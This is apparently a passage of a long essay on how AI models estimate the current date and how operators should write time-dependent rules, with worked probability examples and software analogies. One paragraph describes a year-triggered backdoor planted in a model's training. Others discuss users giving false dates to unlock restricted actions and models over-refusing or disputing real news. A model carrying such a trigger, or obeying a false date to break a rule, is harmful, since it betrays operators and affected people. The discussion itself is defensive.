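Code can also block the action. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a version of the τ² airline test in which a program checks every change the agent tries to make against the rules and the current database. If the change breaks a rule, the program returns an error and leaves the database unchanged. Such a program would have stopped the $490 refund if it included the 24-hour rule, whatever the model's reason for issuing the refund. But it can't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, because the agent makes no change for the program to check. A business that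 wants to prevent both errors should use the lookup result as well as the block.

Programs can make mistakes about time too. A sample program in RT-QA takes the date from the computer's clock and adds a day to find tomorrow's performances at a Beijing arts center. In the published results, runs on October 31 and November 1, 2025, both give tomorrow's date as November 1. That may be a typing error, but the program also doesn't specify a time zone, so on a server set to UTC it would look up the wrong day during the first eight hours of every day in Beijing. Such a bug affects many users at once, but a developer can reproduce it and fix it for all of them.

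The code should take the current time from a reliable clock and the booking time from the database, so that the model supplies only the reservation number. If the model enters the dates itself, it may enter a wrong one, and the code will then calculate the wrong elapsed time. The software should also run the check automatically, since models often don't call a date tool when they need it.

The model still has to interpret the customer's request and the policy. It has to find out which reservation the customer means, why they want to cancel, and whether their insurance covers that reason. For a shop return, it may have to work out whether the return period started at purchase or delivery, or ask whether "3/4/2026" means March 4 or April 3. For the 13-day-old booking, code can determine that the window has closed, but the model has to explain this to a customer who insists they booked that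 morning, and check whether they have a second reservation.

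## How an assistant can estimate the date and choose what to do

Code can check a refund window only if it has access to a clock. An assistant that receives only a question through an API may have no date source, but it still has to answer when someone asks about an embargo or a license. It can estimate the date from its training cutoff, narrow the estimate using any dated text in the conversation, and then compare the consequences of guessing too early with those of guessing too late.

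### Cutoff, release gap and service life

The present date is the sum of three parts:

present date = cutoff + gap before release + time since release.

Models tend to supply only the first and leave the other two at zero. The fine-tuned models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested did this.

Developers publish most of what a model would need to estimate the gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give each model's cutoff and release date, and Anthropic also lists a June 2026 cutoff for the newer Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) give those models' cutoffs. The dates for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, come from Melious, which sells access to open models. The gaps below run from the end of the cutoff month.

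| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 7, 2025 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | April 2026 | 14 to 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | July 2026 | 3 to 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 |
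| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 7, 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 |

Four months is a reasonable estimate of the release gap for a commercial model in late 2026, but a model that learned about release gaps from older text would produce a longer estimate.

The gap also depends on which cutoff it starts from. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data as the cutoff. The model came out two and a half months after that date and seven and a half months after the end of its reliable knowledge. An assistant can estimate the date from either cutoff, as long as the gap it uses is measured from the same one.

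Estimating the time since a model's release requires knowing how long developers keep models in service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest possible retirement dates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as exactly one year after release. Past models have lasted at least that long: 12 months for Claude Opus 4.1, 14 for Sonnet 4.5 and 25 for Haiku 3. As of December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* also put the earliest shutdown dates for its main Gemini models about a year after release.

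OpenAI's models vary more in how long they stay available. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release. According to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a third-party list of release and shutdown dates, GPT-4 lasted more than three and a half years, while GPT-5.3 Chat lasted five months.

A model can also stay in service longer on one platform than on another. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but leave it in the API, where it will run until January 14, 2027. Nobody can retire an open model that people have already downloaded, so it could be in use any length of time after its release.

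### A worked example

Suppose a model's training data end on June 30, 2026, its developer releases it four months later, and people use it evenly over the following twelve months. On average, they use it six months after release, so the mean date of use is 4 + 6 = 10 months after the cutoff, or the end of April 2027. The last ten of the twelve months of use fall in 2027, so the chance that it is already 2027 when someone uses the model is 10/12, or about 83%.

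Fable 5.2 is close to this example. If people use it evenly for a year from November 9, 2026, the new year begins 53 days in, so a given conversation has an 85% chance of taking place in 2027.

The month of the cutoff matters as much as the gap. Fable 5 has a January cutoff and came out on June 9, 2026, so 206 days of its first year fall in 2026. If people use it evenly over that year, the chance that 2027 has begun is 44%. Adding one to the cutoff year would therefore be a poor rule for Fable 5, though it would work well for Fable 5.2.

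Changing the assumptions changes the result for the model with a June cutoff:

| Assumption | Mean date, months after the true cutoff | Chance that 2027 has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Even use over 12 months | 10 | 83% |
| Even use over 24 months | 16 | 92% |
| Use that declines steadily to zero over 12 months | 8 | 69% |
| Even use over 12 months, but the model takes its cutoff to be the end of March | 7 | 58% |
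| Even use over 12 months, with one conversation in ten before release | 9 | 75% |

A model's use may well be heaviest soon after release, because many people move to the next model when it appears. But businesses often stay with a model they have already tested, which increases later use. Developers don't publish monthly usage data, so the 69% and the 92% are both plausible.

Models often place their training cutoff too early. xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but Pęzik and colleagues measured it at late 2024. This is probably because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards. The last few months before the cutoff are therefore thinly covered in the training data, and a model can mistake this thin coverage for the end of its data. A model with no stated cutoff should assume that its cutoff is somewhat later than it seems. A model whose prompt states a cutoff should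 use that date without correction.

The cutoff a model is told can also affect what it recalls. GPT-4o normally gave October 2023 as its cutoff and did not recall any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it described the two leaders' meeting on November 15. They caution that the model might have guessed, since news reports in October had discussed a possible visit.

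Conversations before release are mostly tests. A model that estimates the date by adding ten months to its training cutoff will be wrong in nearly all of them, and a developer may give it a lower score as a result. However, the users who depend on its answers will talk to it after release, so the estimate should be chosen to suit their conversations.

### When to name a year

If someone asks what year it is and there is no date source, the model in the example should say that it is probably 2027 but that it can't be certain. Answering only "I don't know" withholds a useful estimate. This is especially unhelpful when the user has already acknowledged the uncertainty and asked for a best guess, in which case the model should give a single year.

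The guess will sometimes be wrong, and the errors will be concentrated in one period. If Fable 5.2 guessed 2027 on December 5, 2026, it would be wrong for every user until the new year, then right for the next ten months. For Fable 5, the two years are almost equally likely, so it is better to name both unless the user wants only one.

When asked for the current month or day, the model should give a range instead of naming one. If the model is used evenly over a year, no month has much more than an 8% chance of being the current one. The model should also avoid guessing when the date would end up in a record. If a user asks for a dated letter or an invoice, the model should leave the date blank and tell the user, because later readers couldn't tell that the date was a guess.

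### Ranking the date sources

Any date source in the conversation is likely to be better than the estimate. For a decision in which the user has something to gain, a reasonable order is:

1. A clock reading or message timestamp that software supplies in the current turn. It may be in the wrong time zone.
2. A date that software inserted at the start of the conversation. It was right then, but the conversation may be a week old.
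3. Recent entries in the operator's own records, such as the latest order in a shop's database.
4. Search results from several independent publishers.
5. A date that someone typed into a prompt by hand, which may be a leftover from the day it was written.
6. The user's statement, or documents that only the user has supplied.
7. The estimate from the cutoff.

The order of these sources depends on what is at stake. In a chat about dinner plans, the user's statement belongs near the top, because the user almost certainly knows the date and has no reason to lie. It ranks near the bottom here only because the user could gain something from a false date. A source can also have authority over instructions without being reliable about facts, as OpenAI's inserted dates showed.

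Sources 3 and 4 only set a lower bound on the present date, and if a conversation contains several genuine documents, the latest one sets that bound. For example, Willison (2026) quotes a notice about export controls in Claude Opus 5's system prompt. The notice mentions that Anthropic restored access to two models on July 1, 2026, so a model with a May cutoff can rule out all of June.

Dates on web pages are often wrong, but they are usually too early, so they still give a valid lower bound on the current date. Paleka and colleagues explain that sites update pages without changing the publication date, and that sidebars and comments add newer material. For the page dated January that reported October's Nobel Peace Prize, the January bound still holds, and the news raises it to October. The bound fails when a document's date is later than the day it was written. Magazines often print next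 month's date on the cover, and a contract drafted in November may have an effective date in January. The assistant should therefore look for the date of writing or for an event reported in the past tense, and ignore the dates of future events.

A lower bound on the current date can prove only that a date has already passed. A letter dated October 3, 2026, proves that the street trader's license, which ended on August 31, has expired. The same kind of evidence could prove that an embargo is over or that an applicant has turned eighteen, but not that a license is still valid or a refund window still open. The shop's email of December 2 shows that at least 12 days have passed since the shopper bought a coat on November 20, 2025, but the true figure could be 376. To approve the refund, the assistant needs an upper bound, which in practice means it needs a clock.

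### Choosing by cost

Many decisions don't require estimating the date, because the answer is the same on every plausible date. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, an embargo with a March 2026 end date has expired, and a customer born in 1990 is an adult. The date matters only if the answer changes between the latest lower bound on the current date and the end of the model's plausible period of use.

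When it does matter, the assistant can compare two expected costs. Let p be the chance that a restriction applies today, B the cost of breaking it, and W the cost of keeping it needlessly. Lifting the restriction has an expected cost of pB, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Keeping it is better if pB > (1 − p)W, which is the same as

p > W / (B + W).

Meteorologists use a similar rule, the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution such as gritting a road. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the assistant doesn't have to estimate the size of either one.

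Suppose a reporter pastes in a hospital's press release, embargoed until February 1, 2027, and asks the model in the worked example to post a story about it. Publishing early could mislead patients and make the hospital stop trusting the reporter, while waiting needlessly would be an annoyance. If breaking the embargo is 20 times as bad as waiting needlessly, B = 20W and the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the model's use is spread evenly from November 2026 through October 2027, three of the twelve months come before the embargo ends, so p is 25%. This is above the threshold, so the assistant should hold the story.

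The figure of 20 is a judgment, but the result doesn't depend much on it. At p = 25%, the assistant should keep the embargo whenever breaking it is more than three times as bad as a needless delay. With B = 20W, it would lift an embargo without further evidence only if p were below 1/21, or about 4.8%. That limits it to embargoes that ended within about 17 days of the model's release, since 4.8% of a year is about 17 days.

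The even-use assumption fails once the conversation contains a recent document such as an email, because people usually ask about emails soon after receiving them. Suppose the press release came in an email dated January 20, 2027. If every day from that date through the end of October were equally likely, only 12 of 285 days would fall before February. The chance that the embargo still applied, p, would be 4.2%, just under the threshold, and the assistant would post the story. But if half of the reporters who paste in a press release do so within twelve days, p is 50%. An embargoed release is also most useful just before and after the embargo ends, so 25% is probably too low even without the email date. How soon people ask depends on the kind of document, and a user might ask about an old treaty decades after its date.

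The same calculation works for a permission that may have expired, where p is the chance that it has. Suppose a street trader's license runs until August 31, 2027. Two of the model's twelve months of use come after that date, so p is 17%. If trading without a license is 20 times as bad as taking a needless day off, the assistant should not confirm that the trader may set up a stall.

"As Time Goes By" enters the American public domain on January 1, 2027, and the chance that the current date falls in the two months before that change is also 17%. The assistant should decline to reproduce the lyrics if copying them too early is more than five times as bad as refusing needlessly. It would then treat the song as though 2027 had not begun and the license as though August 2027 had passed. These decisions are consistent because neither is a claim about the date.

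A model that commits to a single date loses this flexibility. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem in forecasting contests. A forecaster in 2023 who thinks a presidential election is a toss-up can pick a winner and base every political prediction for 2025 on that choice. Half the time this gives an excellent score, and otherwise all the predictions fail together. This may be a good way to win a contest, but an assistant that applies one guessed year to every rule exposes its users to the same risk of many errors at once.

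### Looking it up, asking and answering conditionally

Keeping and lifting the restriction are not the only options. If the assistant can find out the date at a cost c, it should do so when

c < the smaller of pB and (1 − p)W.

For the embargo, these are 5W and 0.75W. Finding out the date is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than three-quarters of the harm of a needless delay. Calling a clock takes almost no effort, so the assistant should try that first, then search for today's news. Asking the user is a little more burdensome because it interrupts them. At p = 1%, the smaller figure is only 0.2W, and the assistant might reasonably lift the restriction without asking.

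If the user only wants information, a conditional answer is often better than a question. "The embargo holds until February 1, 2027, and you can publish from then on" is correct on any date, and the reporter can check today's date. The assistant can give the Irish employer each lead limit and its start date in one sentence. This also lets users catch mistakes, because the assumed date is visible.

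Models often don't state the date they are assuming. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, a post on LessWrong, describes questions that name a day but no year. When asked for a one-word answer on whether the people ruling Germany on December 7 were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%. For December 12, it gave 20%. The post suggests that the model connected December 7 with the attack on Pearl Harbor and assumed the year was 1941. An answer that named the year would have revealed this assumption.

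A conditional answer has to be short and cover only the dates that would change the answer. Three possible years and two possible amendments give six cases, and a user would rather be asked a clarifying question than read all six. A conditional answer also doesn't help when the assistant must act, such as by approving or refusing a refund. The assistant then has to find out the date or apply the threshold.

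The date estimate also helps the assistant judge whether a rule has changed since the cutoff. If legislators amend a rule about once every five years, at a steady rate, the chance of at least one amendment in ten months is 1 − exp(−10/60), or 15%. For a court fee that changes every January, the chance of a change equals the chance that a new year has begun, which is 83% in the worked example. The assistant should warn about the fee and probably look it up, but a warning about the first rule is worthwhile only if an outdated answer would have serious consequences. These estimates give a model more guidance than an instruction to mention anything that could have changed.

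### Stricter, more trusting and more cautious policies

A developer may prefer a policy that needs no arithmetic, such as always taking the stricter reading. Always taking the stricter reading is predictable, a user can't argue the assistant out of it, and it is right when breaking the rule would be disastrous. For example, if B is a thousand times W, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the calculation gives the same result as the policy in almost every case.

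The strict policy does a lot of harm when applied to ordinary rules. If there is a 1% chance that an embargo still applies and B = 20W, the expected harm is 0.99W from keeping it and 0.2W from lifting it. Out of 1,000 such requests, the policy would refuse about 990 unnecessarily. Someone also has to decide whom the policy should restrict. For example, when a landlord asks for a tenant's last day and the notice period may have changed, the longer period restricts the landlord, while the shorter one restricts the tenant.

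Always trusting the user's date works well in most conversations, because users can check a calendar and an assistant that disputes the year, as Gemini 3 did, is nearly always wrong. The policy fails for the small share of requests in which a false date benefits the user, which are the requests the operator wanted a rule for.

An assistant that refuses to apply any time-dependent rule without a date treats the customer born in 1990 like the one born in 2008, although only the second customer's age is in doubt. It also restricts people needlessly whenever the rule would have allowed the request. When the rule imposes a duty, refusing to answer can be the more lenient choice, because if the Irish employer gets no answer about the lead limit, the worker may stay at work. Refusing is still appealing because it seems honest, and it would push developers to supply a date.

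### When a false date would unlock something

Suppose the reporter now writes that it is February 10, 2027, and that the embargo is over. This is evidence, and its strength depends on how many people would lie. Assume that everyone who asks after the embargo has ended states the date truthfully, and that a share ℓ of those who ask before it ends falsely claim that it has ended. The chance that the embargo still applies, given the claim, is

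pℓ / (pℓ + 1 − p).

With p = 25%, the chance is 1.6% if 5% would lie and 9.1% if 30% would. At B = 20W, the assistant should believe the reporter if fewer than 15% would lie. That threshold falls to 3% for a rule that is 100 times as bad to break as to keep needlessly, such as a limit that protects children. Nobody has good numbers for how often people lie to assistants about the date, so these thresholds are more useful for comparing rules than for deciding a single case.

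An assistant can also use its estimate of the date to identify users' claims about the date that are impossible or very unlikely. A user can't be writing in March 2026 to a model trained on text from June 2026. Anthropic has retired most of its models within about two years, so a Claude model running on Anthropic's own API should reject a claim that it is 2050. An open model on a private computer can't rule that out as firmly, though the claim would still be odd. An honest user would normally give a date a few months after the model's release, but a careful liar would also choose a date in that range.

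An assistant's trust in a date the user states should depend on whether that date helps the user. Suppose a shopper asks for a refund on a coat bought in 2025 and mentions that it is December 2026. If that date means the refund period has ended, the assistant can believe it, because the shopper gains nothing by saying so. If the stated date would instead make the shopper eligible for a refund, the assistant should look for a source the shopper does not control, such as the shop's clock.

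A seventeen-year-old who would lie about today's date would probably also lie about their date of birth, since that is easier. Checking today's date therefore helps enforce an age limit only if the birth date comes from a document or an existing account.

A stated date can easily change what a model claims to know. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 an earlier date, it stopped claiming to know past economic figures. The share of such claims also fell from 63% to zero for Llama 3.3 and from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o, although it rose from 37% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The models had been told to pretend, so these results don't show that they would believe a false date. But they do mean that a model's fluency about a date isn't evidence that it has checked the date.

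Van Adrichem and colleagues mention a more deliberate attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that it behaves badly only when it takes the year to be a particular one, then triggers the behavior by stating that year. Having the model weigh a rule's downsides would not stop this, because the attacker has changed the model itself. Code outside the model that takes the date from a clock and blocks forbidden actions would still work.

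In ordinary cases the assistant can express its doubts politely. It can write the reporter's story on the assumption that it is February 10, mention that it has no clock of its own, and leave the posting to a program that checks the time. An honest reporter gets the story at once, and the check delays posting by a few seconds at most. If the date was false, the program holds the story until February 1.

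## How to write a rule for a model that may not know the date

Anyone writing a rule for a model, such as a refund policy or a line in a specification, should assume that the model will read it months or years later and may have no date or a wrong one. OpenAI's models, for instance, keep following the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI trained them on for as long as they are in service. Even a correct date may not be enough. In the Vietnamese tests, most models that answered without reasoning kept using the old map even when their system prompt gave the current date.

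Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because software also ships with facts that go out of date and runs on machines whose clocks can be wrong. Some of their solutions work for written instructions too, and rule writers can also learn from some of their mistakes.

### Computers that start up in the past

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that confirms its identity and is valid between two dates. If the computer's clock shows a date outside that range, the browser can't verify that the site is secure and shows an error page, according to Firefox's *How to troubleshoot time related errors on secure websites*. A slow clock can make a new certificate seem not to be valid yet, and a fast one can make a valid certificate seem expired.

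A wrong clock can also prevent its own correction. The blog post *Systemd's clock-epoch for RTC-less systems* (2021) describes a Raspberry Pi, a small computer without a battery-powered clock, that restarted with a date years in the past. The machine looked up internet addresses for a home network over an encrypted connection. With the wrong date, it rejected the lookup service's certificates. Without address lookups it could not reach a time server, so the clock stayed wrong. Gemini 3 had much the same problem when it dismissed real news as fake because of the dates.

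The program that starts up many Linux computers, systemd, gets out of this loop by storing an earliest possible date:

1. The build process writes a date into the program. Poettering (2022), in *Initial system date and time set by systemd*, explains that this is typically when someone built the package or released that version.
2. Early in startup, systemd compares the clock with the stored date. If the clock is behind, systemd moves it forward to that date.
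3. A companion service then checks a file that it updates whenever it gets the time from the network, and at intervals in between. If the file's timestamp is later than the clock, the service moves the clock forward again.
4. Once the network works, the service fetches the actual time.

The build date stored in a program is a safe lower bound on the current date because the program can't run before it is built. A model's release date is a safe lower bound for the same reason.

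The bound can still be too old to be useful. On the Raspberry Pi it was earlier than the certificates, so the blog post's writer set the computer to refresh the stored date about every 17 minutes. In a related Ubuntu bug, *time-epoch never changes in SRUs*, operating system updates did not change the earliest date. A company that runs an assistant can avoid this by having its software write the date into the prompt at every deployment.

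Systemd also rejects clock times more than 15 years after its build date. Red Hat's *RHEL 9* support page describes a computer whose clock read April 2039, which systemd set back to the build date in March 2024. A limit this wide catches only absurd dates, such as a user's claim that it is 2050.

The prompt should say "It is no earlier than December 1, 2026," without specifying today's date. When a computer's clock is behind, systemd sets it to the earliest possible date, which does little harm because the date only has to be close enough for certificate checks until the real time arrives. A model without a clock tool never gets the real time. If its prompt gave the earliest date as today's date, the model would assume too early a date, as models already tend to do.

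### Security lists that expire

A different problem for Google's Chrome browser is that its built-in lists go stale. One of them supports Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates so that anyone can spot one issued by mistake or fraud. A certificate comes with signed receipts from some of these logs, and Chrome accepts receipts only from logs on its list. New logs open from time to time, so a browser with an old list would reject good certificates whose receipts came from logs missing from the list.

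Google publishes the list every day with a new timestamp, and Chrome regularly downloads the newest copy. When Chrome checks a certificate, it first looks at the list's timestamp. If the list is no more than 70 days old, Chrome enforces the logging requirement. Otherwise, it skips that requirement but still does the other certificate checks.

Chrome used to count the 70 days from the day Google built the browser. *Dynamically-updatable CT Log Lists in Chrome & Changes to CT Enforcement Window* (O'Brien, 2021) announced the switch to counting from the list's own timestamp. *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation* (Stark, 2022) explains a similar change to another list, which fixes the cryptographic keys that certain sites may use. If someone built a browser today from old source code, the build date would make an old list look new.

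System prompts can go out of date too. Anthropic published one in September 2026 with a copyright boundary that was right in 2024. A prompt's publication date doesn't show when anyone last checked each rule in it, so a fact that can go out of date needs its own date beside it.

Letting a list expire can also cause failures. In 2016, Chrome's developers began requiring certificates issued by the company Symantec after June 1 of that year to appear in the logs. Each build's list of trusted logs expired after ten weeks, but the requirement did not, so every such certificate then failed the check. Chromium's *WebView FAQ for Symantec Certificate Transparency Issue* explains that the affected pages stopped loading in Android's WebView, the component that displays web pages inside apps. For one build, this was due to happen on December 27, 2016. The developers fixed the bug by making the software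 ignore the result of the check once the list had expired.

Prompt writers can easily introduce the same bug. Suppose a court's assistant must accept only the fees in an attached table and must disregard the table after December 31. On January 1, it would have to reject every payment. Anyone who gives a fact an end date also has to specify what the assistant should do after that date.

### Storing the law with its dates

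Some governments and researchers write tax and benefit law as computer code, a practice known as rules as code. OpenFisca, an open-source system for doing this, stores each legal value with the day it took effect. In its documentation, an invented tax on salaries is 20% from January 2015, 25% from January 2016 and 30% from January 2017. A program can look up the rate in force on a given day.

Formulas can also have dates. From 2017, the example tax no longer applies to the first 1,000 of salary, so someone earning 3,000 owes 750 in December 2016 and 600 in January 2017. An abolished tax gets an end date, which is the last day it applies.

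OpenFisca's *Parameters* page also explains that each value can carry a reference to the law behind it, and that a planned change can be marked "expected" to distinguish it from values already enacted. An assistant asked about the EU's AI Act in the spring of 2026 needed that distinction, because the delay was then only a proposal.

Storing rules with their dates does not prevent ordinary mistakes. The 2017 formula printed in the documentation takes the smaller of zero and the part of the salary above 1,000 when it should take the larger, so someone earning 3,000 would owe nothing. One test on each side of the change would reveal the error.

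A less obvious weakness is that OpenFisca keeps using the last entry for all later dates. For January 2022, it returns a rate of 30%, the value from 2017. PolicyEngine's *Writing parameters* describes the same behavior in another such system. This is a sensible default because laws stay in force until someone changes them, but the file looks the same whether the rate never changed or nobody has checked it since 2017. A model's memory of the law has the same defect. A "last checked" date would distinguish the two cases. For example, an Irish employer could store each lead limit with its starting date and the date someone last compared it with the law.

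### Drafting choices

If a date can be calculated, the rule should give a formula instead of a fixed year. Anthropic could replace "first published before 1929" with "first published more than 95 calendar years before the current one," and add, "If you don't know the current year, use 2026." A fixed year is a safe fallback here because an outdated one only makes the model too strict. A fixed court fee isn't a safe fallback, because fees can go up or down. If legislators can change a date, a formula won't work, so the rule should name the official text to consult.

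The writer should also name the source of the date and say which source prevails if two conflict. Software can put "As of December 5, 2026" at the start of each question, which worked better in the Vietnamese tests than a line in the system prompt. Having the software give the model only the version of the rule in force is safer still.

A rule needs a separate instruction for when the date is missing, because otherwise the model has to decide for itself what to do. Android's policy on certificate logs has an explicit instruction for missing data. The phone skips the check if its list is more than 70 days old, and also if it has no list.

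In that case, the right action depends on which mistake is worse. Browsers show an error page when a certificate has expired, but when a list of logs has expired they only switch off one check, because the others still protect the user. Strictness can do harm even in security. Acer, Stark and colleagues report in *Where the Wild Warnings Are* that harmless conditions trigger hundreds of millions of false browser warnings a month, and that these undermine trust in real ones. The previous section gave a threshold for this choice, based on the harm each mistake would do. The rule's writer can usually judge those harms better than the model can, and can make the choice once for everyone.

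A review date is meant for the people who maintain a rule, because a model can follow "Ignore this rule after June 2027" only if it knows when June 2027 has passed. A reminder in an editor's calendar works whether or not the model knows the date, and so does a program that refuses to deploy a prompt whose review is overdue. Google automatically renews the timestamp on its list of logs every day, even when nothing has changed. That makes sense because Google maintains the list itself, but for a statute, automatic renewal would be useless unless someone had checked the law.

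Finally, the date should vary in testing. Developers could reproduce the 2016 bug by setting a computer's clock 70 days ahead, and doing this before release would have exposed it. For an assistant, the tests should include:

- several dates on each side of the change, because answers vary somewhat with any change of date;
- no date at all;
- an old date left in the prompt, and a false one from the user;
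- similar rules that have not changed, to catch a model that invents amendments.

### An embargo instruction, before and after

Suppose a news organization runs an assistant that drafts and posts stories, and its system prompt contains this instruction:

> Respect press embargoes. Do not share embargoed material until it has been released.

The instruction doesn't tell the assistant how to find out whether the embargo is over, or whether drafting a story for the reporter counts as sharing. A usable version is longer:

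> An embargo ends at the time printed on the press release. Take the current time from the timestamp on the latest message, and convert both times to UTC before comparing them. Until the embargo ends, you may help the reporter draft the story, but do not post it or send it to anyone else. If there is no timestamp, the current date is no earlier than [deployment date], so an embargo that ended before that day is over. Treat any other embargo as still in force and tell the reporter when it ends. Do not post a story just because someone in the conversation says the embargo is over. We are cautious because early publication can mislead patients and lose us a hospital's trust, while a short delay rarely does harm. If the release gives no end time or time zone, ask.

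The software fills in the deployment date. If that is December 1, 2026, a release embargoed until March 3, 2026 is already public even when the timestamp is missing, so the assistant doesn't delay it. If a release is embargoed until February 1, 2027, the assistant would write the draft but wait to post it. Without the conversion to UTC, it could post a story up to five hours before a New York embargo ended.

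Refusing to rely on a date from the conversation is stricter than necessary for most reporters, who are honest. It causes them little trouble if the posting software checks its own clock. The editor can be responsible for the review date and keep it outside the prompt.

### Expiry, judgment and length

A rule that expires may remove a protection that people still need. Firefox's developers had this problem with the browser's built-in lists. In *increase preloaded information lifetimes*, keeler wrote that the expiry date assumed a new version every six weeks and left at most two weeks to spare. Once the gap between versions grew to eight weeks, there was no time to spare, and even people who updated promptly could lose the protection for a time.

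Chrome's developers reduced the problem by delivering the list of logs separately from the browser. An old browser can now renew its list without a full update, and O'Brien expected more browsers to enforce the check as a result. A written rule should likewise stay in force when a fact in it expires. When the review date for the lead limit passes, the assistant should keep applying the last known limit and warn that it may be out of date. Chrome can skip a check because it has a second safeguard, but a worker has none. An automatic end date also gives people a reason to lie about the date, so a rule that protects others should end only when a person edits the text.

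Another objection is that a model may follow a detailed default where its own judgment would do better. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution, made this argument in general terms in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He said that models often follow strict rules and get worse results than if they had used their understanding of how people normally behave. He also said that models apply an instruction more sensibly when they know the reasons for it.

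The argument is convincing about matters that a model can judge, but a model that reasons well about embargoes may still have no way of telling whether it is January or March. The embargo instruction therefore specifies the date source and the default, and gives a reason to guide the model in cases it doesn't cover. For example, a hospital might lift an embargo early after a leak, making the printed time wrong. A model that knows the purpose of the rule is more likely to suggest calling the hospital than to repeat that the embargo ends on Monday.

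Length is also a concern. The embargo instruction grew from two sentences to three paragraphs, and twenty such rules would bury the assistant's other instructions. But most of the added text isn't specific to embargoes, so a prompt can state it once, in a passage that names the date source, gives the earliest possible date and explains what to do without a timestamp. Each rule then needs only its own dates and the safer direction in which to err. Rules that only require subtraction can move from the prompt into code. A developer can measure whether the remaining text distracts the model by running the assistant's ordinary tasks with and without it, using several dates and wordings.

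### Telling models that their knowledge will be out of date

A commenter on Jeff Kaufman's post about Gemini 3 proposed a more general remedy, which is to tell models in their specification that their knowledge will at some point be months out of date, and that search results will then surprise them about as much as they would surprise someone who had gone months without news.

This is a good idea because, unlike a fixed year, it stays true however long the model is in use. It also addresses Gemini's tendency to treat unfamiliar news as suspect. Anthropic's app prompt has a similar passage, but developers who use Claude through the API don't get it. Text in a specification could still shape the model they use through training. Carlsmith thinks such documents matter more for creating and grading training data than as instructions given to a model.

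A single sentence may not do much, just as a general reminder about elapsed time barely helped agents. Developers should therefore turn the sentence into many training examples in which a model encounters unfamiliar news, accepts it and continues with the task. Some examples should involve facts that have not changed, so that the model doesn't learn to assume that everything has.

The wording should also allow for more than "months," since some models stay in use for years. A specification could read: "People will use you for months or years after your training data end. Expect events and rules you don't recognize, and check the current version of a rule when it matters." This wording would not help with errors like GPT-5.5's in the Vietnamese tests, where the model already had both the date and the new rule.

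The commenter also suggested training a set of small add-ons to the model's weights, each for a different period, and switching to a new one every month. This could help an application that has no other date source. But the developer would have to test the model again after each switch, and nobody could make the owners of downloaded models install the updates. The add-ons might also change the year a model gives when asked but not its choice of tense, as mostly happened with training on shifted years in the Stanford experiments. Where software can insert the date from a clock, the model gets the exact day with almost no extra work.
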